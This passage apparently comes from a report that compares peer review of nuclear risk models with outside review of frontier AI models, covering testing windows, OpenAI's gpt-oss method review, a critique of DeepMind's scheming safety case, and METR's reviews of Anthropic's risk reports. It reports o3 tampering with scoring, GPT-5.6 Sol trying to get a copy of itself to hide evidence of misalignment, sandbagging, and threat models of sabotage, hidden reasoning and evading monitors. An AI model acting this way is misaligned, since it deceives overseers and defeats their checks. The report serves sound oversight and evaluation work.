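The evidence that peer review makes these models more accurate is mostly indirect. The Lewis group found errors that the study's own staff had missed or defended, which shows what a well-resourced review can do in a year, but not that a routine review of one plant does as well. The NRC is willing to skip its own in-depth review, which shows that it trusts the system but also makes it less likely to find an error that peer reviewers miss. A fair test would plant errors for reviewers to find, as the *BMJ* trial did.

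The 2014 draft reports that the quality of recent reviews varied considerably, especially for hazards such as fires and earthquakes, because some models were unfinished when the team arrived and some teams lacked expertise. NRC staff also objected to owners closing findings as "documentation only". If missing paperwork had kept reviewers from assessing part of a model, that part remained unreviewed even after the owner supplied the paperwork.

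The main drawback of peer review is that it takes experts' time. The draft describes the pool of reviewers as too small and not growing, because experienced people retired as new ones learned the work. According to the draft, most ways of closing findings would take less than two months, while a review by the NRC would take much longer. But one peer review can support many applications, so the NRC does not have to examine the same model from scratch each time.

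### Faster licensing

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for final decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. In the same executive order, he told the agency to cut its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, to the minimum the law requires, and to limit the panel's licensing reviews to novel or noteworthy issues. Bowman had presented the 2020 guide to this committee.

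The order leaves peer review of risk models in place and probably makes the NRC more dependent on it. Staff with a fixed deadline have less time to pursue a doubtful assumption, and fewer outside experts will look at the application after them. The deadline puts the most pressure on the extra work that new plants may require. The 2020 guide said that staff might need to examine the models for these plants more deeply, and that parts of the usual process may not be feasible for them.

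Many of the proposed reactors use coolants other than ordinary water, and engineers have much less operating experience with them. In August 2026 the NRC issued a revised trial guide for such designs, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), with comments due by 19 October. In the original version, the NRC promised only to "help reduce the need" for its own in-depth review, whereas the guide for conventional reactors removes that need. The caution is sensible because a peer reviewer can check the fault-tree logic of a new design but cannot supply failure data that nobody has collected.

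## Outside review before release at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI companies usually give outside evaluators between three working days and three weeks with a new model, while the US nuclear regulator now has 18 months to decide on a new reactor. Outsiders have also examined the reasoning behind two companies' tests. In 2025 OpenAI asked three reviewers to criticise its plan for testing gpt-oss, whose weights it was about to publish. In 2026 an independent team published a critique of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

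### How long evaluators have with a model

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, has the most complete list of testing times. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 match those published by METR and OpenAI.

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
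| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
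| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers do not publish testing times, so the table may not be typical. For Google DeepMind, miclchen found only a statement that outside groups had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training has finished.

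Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on 7 August, though it had to deliver preliminary results by 1 August. Every other window in the table is shorter than 20 business days. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better evaluation science had made the GPT-5 evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

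Too little time before release can prevent an outside reviewer from formally assessing a model, as happened with Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless", and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the time allowed for testing was sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. There were also complaints about what OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI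 development*, the company had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to see how far someone could train them for misuse. A former employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of final models.

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required it to fine-tune models for testing.

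The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released the model but never said how long each of them could use it. METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which is more than a reader would expect from the "days" in the headlines, although other testers may have had less. Heidecke's point about automation is only partly convincing, because automation speeds up running the tests more than it speeds up understanding the results. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, fell by more than half once people had read the runs.

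### The plan for testing gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that, after the release, attackers could fine-tune the models to cause harm and OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access. Testing only the models' default behaviour would therefore have missed much of the risk.

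OpenAI instead tried to estimate what a skilled and well-funded group could get from the larger model by training it further. It trained unreleased versions of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and made them as capable as it could in biology or hacking. It then assessed whether they reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High.

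METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang were the method's outside reviewers. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper on the method and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and held a one-hour question session. The draft contained preliminary results for an earlier model, o4-mini. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the reviewers' comments, so it could still use them to improve the tests.

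But OpenAI kept the scope narrow. In its summary of the review, METR (2025) explains that a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either add tests or help bring out the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also allowed recommendations about safeguards. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI also did not ask METR about groups with more resources than the plan assumed, such as a biology company that retrained the model for legitimate work and then published the result.

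The table lists the recommendations that METR marked as most urgent, followed by the urgent ones that OpenAI declined.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Adopted: reran the models on a corrected version and added a similar, unpublished test |
| Train the model on material closer to that test | Adopted |
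| Show how scores rise when the model gets more attempts | Adopted, although METR found a plot for only one evaluation |
| State what resources a weaker attacker would have | Adopted |
| Separate refusals from genuine inability | Adopted |
| Give clear criteria for reaching High | Partly addressed: OpenAI explained its use of ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |
| Apply a stronger setup, which picks the best of several attempts, to every test | Declined: OpenAI had tried it in part and expected little gain |
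| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly | Declined: no other test gave the same signal, and wider changes were out of scope |
| Measure how far an open model could fill gaps left by a closed model's refusals | Declined: closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would say little |

METR considered ProtocolQA especially important, while another reviewer apparently wanted OpenAI to drop it. When reviewers disagree, the developer has to choose, and it helps that OpenAI published its reason.

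OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. Its model card explains why it declined the other three urgent recommendations but does not list the eight others it declined. METR says OpenAI privately explained why it had rejected some of METR's suggestions. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as adopted and METR counts as only partly addressed.

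### The criteria nobody outside could see

That request mattered more than a difference of one in the count. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A conclusion that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High would therefore depend heavily on ProtocolQA and on where OpenAI had set the threshold.

The choice of baseline did not matter on ProtocolQA, where every model scored below both the median expert (42%) and the experts' consensus answers (54%). It did matter on a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, where every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63% but none reached the consensus score of 80%. For the new laboratory test that OpenAI added, the threshold was the 80th percentile of only 12 experts, which is close to the third-best score.

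OpenAI first told METR that it used "a holistic process" to decide whether to classify a model as High. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders had no proof that it had set them before seeing the scores. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

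METR published its summary in October, 11 weeks after the release, and a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the text. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions. But its original discussion of the criteria for High compared the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper, and OpenAI had METR remove the comparison because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The public therefore cannot see how that part of the paper changed after the review.

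SecureBio tested the model as well as the method. A version fine-tuned for harm generally did better on SecureBio's biology tasks than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the most capable open model available for comparison, but worse than o3. On its own, that result suggests the release would give attackers something new.

Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was preparing the release. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with gpt-oss-120b, so it concluded that publishing the weights would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models, which tended to make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Still, OpenAI's follow-up replaced the outside result on the point that favoured release.

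Publishing the weights made later checks easier because any well-equipped group could evaluate gpt-oss-120b without asking OpenAI. In its November progress report, METR (2025) lists the model among those whose capabilities it had evaluated.

### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Eleven months later, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) published an outside critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

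DeepMind's argument has two steps. It first claims that a scheming model needs two abilities to cause severe harm ($H$): stealth at the level of the most skilled humans ($S$) and at least basic awareness of its own situation ($A$). It then uses tests to argue that the model lacks at least one of them. In symbols,

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

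The logic is valid, and it means DeepMind does not have to prove that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the claim that severe harm requires both abilities, and testing the model cannot establish that claim.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow the group. They then checked the argument step by step, worked out how the model could cause harm, and built three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the authors' tendency to look for support for their own argument.

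The reviewers worked from published material. Phuong clarified the main claim before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis, a description of the system around the model or details of how staff would oversee it, though DeepMind may not have written such documents.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, though the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it. DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as losses above one billion dollars, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The claim covered "internal deployment", but DeepMind did not specify whether that meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

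The most important criticism concerns DeepMind's claim about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only an intuitive analogy.

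They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to act covertly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated two billion dollars or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars.

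Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, so they do not show that a scheming AI could do such damage on purpose without being caught first. But the CrowdStrike case contradicts DeepMind's claim, as worded, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. A model with access to a similar update system might be able to cause severe harm with a single change that looked like a mistake.

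The reviewers also found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. The safety case could also go out of date quickly, because developers work to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful.

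### What the DeepMind review achieved

The main text of the critique reports no reply from DeepMind, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepMind accepted any of the criticisms or changed a later safety case. The review also came too late to affect the model's original release.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that even a limited outside review can find problems that change what a safety case covers and how far decision-makers can rely on it. They are judging their own work, however, and DeepMind had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses in human oversight that they raised. They also held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, although it may have been a research paper. Still, a reader would want to know what "severe harm" means under either standard, and it took outside reviewers to press for a definition.

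Four person-months for one round of review would be hard to fit into most release schedules. But the reviewers, especially those with experience of AI and safety assurance, noticed on first reading much of what they later worked out in detail. They say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A few experienced people could probably do that first reading in days, leaving the developer some time to respond before release.

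The team credits DeepMind with making an unusually explicit argument and publishing its tests, and worries that criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases at all. It recommends that developers disclose the existence of any evidence they must keep secret, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

### Reviewing the method and testing the model

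Reviewing a method can show whether a test, done properly, would support the developer's conclusion. The gpt-oss reviewers found that checks were missing before OpenAI ran the experiments, and the DeepMind reviewers questioned a premise that more testing could not have fixed. Both groups needed documents more than access to the model. But METR could not establish from its review of the gpt-oss method that OpenAI had run the tests correctly or that the trained model was below High.

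Testing a model can reveal behaviour that nobody would predict from a description of the method. When METR tested o3, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in five of 24 attempts at one programming task. Across all tasks, o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of attempts. By the formula for clean trials in the first section, it could take about 300 attempts to see behaviour that rare even once, which is one reason a few extra days of testing can matter.

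Evaluators still have to decide how to interpret their results. During its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then identified seven problematic tasks among its own, and excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The choice of scoring rule made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

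The answers to some questions about a model depend on how the company built it. METR based its conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk partly on statements from OpenAI, including that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these statements and said it had not verified them. If one of them were false, METR's scores might not have shown it.

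By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it was asking for more than assurances. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR (2026) warned that further training might only teach models to evade monitoring more successfully. It wrote that a traditional evaluation before release could not rule this out because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

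## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's published reviews

METR reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports after reading material that the public does not see, and then publicly states whether it accepts Anthropic's conclusion. OpenAI's reviewers for gpt-oss, by contrast, could comment only on the testing method.

METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low. But in May 2026 it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support that conclusion. In November it thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that the company did not believe they had reached.

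### The pilot report on sabotage

According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

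Anthropic put the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at very low but not negligible, for three general reasons. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October, when both models were already in use. For the review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and samples of data from earlier tests. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assurances to complete, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. These exchanges helped Anthropic notice a miscommunication among its staff about training methods that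 could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about reasoning that Opus 4 does not write out. The model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic argued that it could not keep a complicated plot out of that text. METR replied that the model might not need to write out a simple misaligned impulse before acting on it. METR thought this was unlikely, and that Opus 4 was too limited for such an impulse to create much risk.

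Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then use it less and give it fewer chances to cause harm. METR answered that such a model might gain by misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had since revised its report. In the 1970s, by contrast, one company counted 45 deficiencies in the draft of the Reactor Safety Study and found that 34 remained in the final version.

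METR also checked what Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the cuts were small and that the stated reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity, were accurate. Two of the cuts mattered to METR's conclusion: how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had shared this information with the reviewers. Readers of a redacted document normally can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds, but in this case METR had read both versions and could tell them.

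### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The sabotage report followed late on 10 February, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). METR received a copy the next day and asked more than two dozen questions about it. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR published reviews of both versions on 12 March.

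METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it raised two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. The second was that Anthropic's assessment had missed some mildly misaligned behaviour that METR knew of, so METR suspected that there was more. METR recorded its position as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic.

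METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small staff survey, and METR didn't think a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere in the report. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those environments, which reassured METR considerably.

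The report had five redacted passages. METR thought that disclosing any of them in full would do Anthropic some harm and give the public little information about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its next review relied much more heavily on this kind of evidence.

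### What 16 employees thought

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was broader and included a section on the danger that AI would automate research and development. A model that could do the work of AI researchers could speed up the creation of more capable models, perhaps faster than anyone could make them safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low catastrophic risk of this kind because it was not close to being able to take over the research.

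Opus 4.6's scores on most of the relevant automated tests were by then too close to the maximum to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

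Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic sent the five direct messages to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no.

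METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered the range of answer options a significant flaw. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would tick the same box, so they could all tick it even if everyone thought replacement was nearly as likely as not. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

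The second round of questions could also have biased the result. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model meets the threshold, and a quarter of the people on each side tick the wrong box. In the first count, six people say the model meets the threshold, three of them by mistake. If the company goes back only to those six, the count falls to three, because nobody contacts the fourth person, who ticked the wrong box. METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of what they said.

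The survey's wording may have pushed in the same direction. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", naming the safety level that a yes would have supported, and told employees in the introduction that their answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out. In the table with the most important question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

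METR treated the sample size as a minor issue. If the 16 participants had been a random sample and all had said no, the formula for clean trials in the first section would still allow about 17% of staff to disagree. METR had a more serious doubt about whether anyone could answer such a question well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It was even more sceptical of their guesses about the limits of a model they had hardly used, and it asked Anthropic to report what access participants had been given and for how long.

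The argument had two gaps that better survey answers would not have fixed. One was in Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, which assumed that a model would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but said Anthropic needed to argue for it.

METR also pointed out that AI can speed up research greatly before it replaces the researchers. Say that carrying out experiments takes 80% of the work and choosing what to study takes the other 20%. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and people still do the second, a project takes

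$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{10} = 0.28$$

of its former time, which is a speed-up of about 3.6. Every employee could truthfully answer that the model cannot replace a researcher while progress runs at more than three times its old pace.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR grades each major claim on "adequacy of information" (whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly) and "analytical rigor" (whether the reasoning supports the claim). On each, METR can mark the claim as sufficient, as having a significant issue, or as having a critical issue. A significant issue creates real uncertainty but leaves the report's main conclusion standing, while a critical issue makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR then states whether it agrees with the claim. These are the grades from the updated May review.

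| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
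| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the model's limits, its reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not graded | Yes |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but was unsure that the conclusion followed from the premise. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this work, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous science during its months of public use. METR wrote that, based on the evidence in the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

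METR marked no issues in the table as critical, even though it judged the report's evidence inadequate. Under METR's definition, an issue is critical only if it makes METR reject the report's conclusion, and METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence. METR says that without that evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if Anthropic could not supply enough. The grades therefore depend partly on when METR gave them, and METR might have graded the same survey more harshly in February.

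METR published two versions of the review. The original, which METR recommends that readers use, covers the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It drops a significant issue, that the missing answer was counted as a no, and a minor one, that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question.

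This is a decent way to let a developer correct mistakes without hiding them. The American nuclear industry struggled for years over who decides whether an owner has fixed a fault. METR removed the two issues before seeing a published correction because it expected one, though it promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion.

### Ninety-two days after release

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
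|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| 10 February | Anthropic publishes the sabotage report | 5 |
| 6 March | METR begins its review of the automated research section | 29 |
| 12 March | METR publishes its sabotage reviews | 35 |
| 25 March | METR sends Anthropic a draft list of disagreements | 48 |
| 14 April | METR sends a draft review | 68 |
| 27 April | METR sends both final versions | 81 |
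| 8 May | METR publishes | 92 |

On 5 February, Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from months of public use that later helped persuade METR. It did have evidence beyond the survey and shared some of it privately, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful but still insufficient. As far as an outsider can tell, Anthropic's judgement about this risk was correct when it released Opus 4.6, but its argument was not enough to establish that.

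A few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If a model had a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, three months would pass without one about 97% of the time. METR more sensibly used the period as evidence about what Opus 4.6 can do. If the model could have automated a scientific field, some of its many users would probably have noticed and talked about it. That inference is weaker for AI research, because a company whose model is speeding up the company's own work has commercial reasons not to disclose this.

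A developer also can't collect this kind of evidence before a release, and a dangerous model would do its damage during the months spent collecting it.

Before METR finished its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR notes that neither the risk report nor the review applied to it. By May, the review no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model, but it was still useful as criticism of a method that the company might use again.

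METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and during the pilot phase Anthropic kept a general right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto and asked for no redactions. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the result never appeared. Even an unused veto may influence what a reviewer writes. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

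### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026). The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The report covered events up to 15 July, and METR reviewed two of its sections.

For the first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had the right to veto and redact, and again made no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarized METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

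METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, the same day as its separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive non-public data, far more than in May. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

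In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about AI that improves itself, Rodriguez explains the threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The threshold therefore comes before the risk is high, so METR could call the risk low and still think Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. If METR is right, Anthropic should have had those protections in place by July.

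The dispute was over a small difference. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the version METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

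That seems right. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic's belief that the figure was probably too high would lower this chance, but hardly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". Without a reviewer who had read the private version, the public would not have learned how close the decision was.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, later went further than the formal review. She wrote that, on her reading of METR's acceleration study and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The study describes the situation in October, three months after the cut-off for the August report.

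Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to the acceleration study on 5 November but did not mention the review of the risk report by name. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress inside the company, including where Anthropic stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. He did not say whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

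### Chemical and biological weapons

METR did not review the parts of the February report on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the relevant expertise. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test in the first section, carried out a pilot review of the weapons section in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, treats SecureBio's review as an example to follow. A third party given all the non-public data behind a risk judgement, and answers to its follow-up questions, could publish its own conclusion about the risk. The analysis criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no such outside assessment for Mythos 5.1, even though the company's judgement relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident.

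The case for a review like SecureBio's is stronger here than for automated research, because more of the evidence has to stay secret. A reviewer who is allowed to read that evidence but publishes only a judgement reveals very little that would help an attacker.

Reading the written argument also has limits. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict, Constantin reports. A biologist who read the February report could have checked whether the filters would be enough, but would have needed access to the systems, or an employee who knew and said so, to find out that they were off.

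### Timing, good faith and the choice of referee

These reviews disclose more to the public than any other outside review of AI described so far. METR lists and grades each of its disagreements, quotes the claims it disputes and tells readers when private information changed its mind. For the pilot, it had more access than in any of its previous evaluations. In May, Anthropic accepted that METR would publish a review calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A company interested only in good publicity might have vetoed that review.

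The reviews also seem to have had some effect. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic rely less on a survey and more on leading indicators such as trends in algorithmic efficiency. By August, Anthropic was estimating the speed-up of its research as a number, which METR was able to recalculate from the data.

But none of the five reviews could have stopped the release of the models it covered. Anthropic might answer that risk reports concern the continuing use of models, and that it could still restrict a model if a review went badly. That is a fair answer for models whose weights it has not published, but it is less reassuring for automated research, where the danger comes partly from how a company uses a model internally. METR's finding about the early-warning threshold came 113 days after the July cut-off. If progress was by then twice as fast as before, those 16 weeks brought as much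 progress as about 32 weeks at the old rate.

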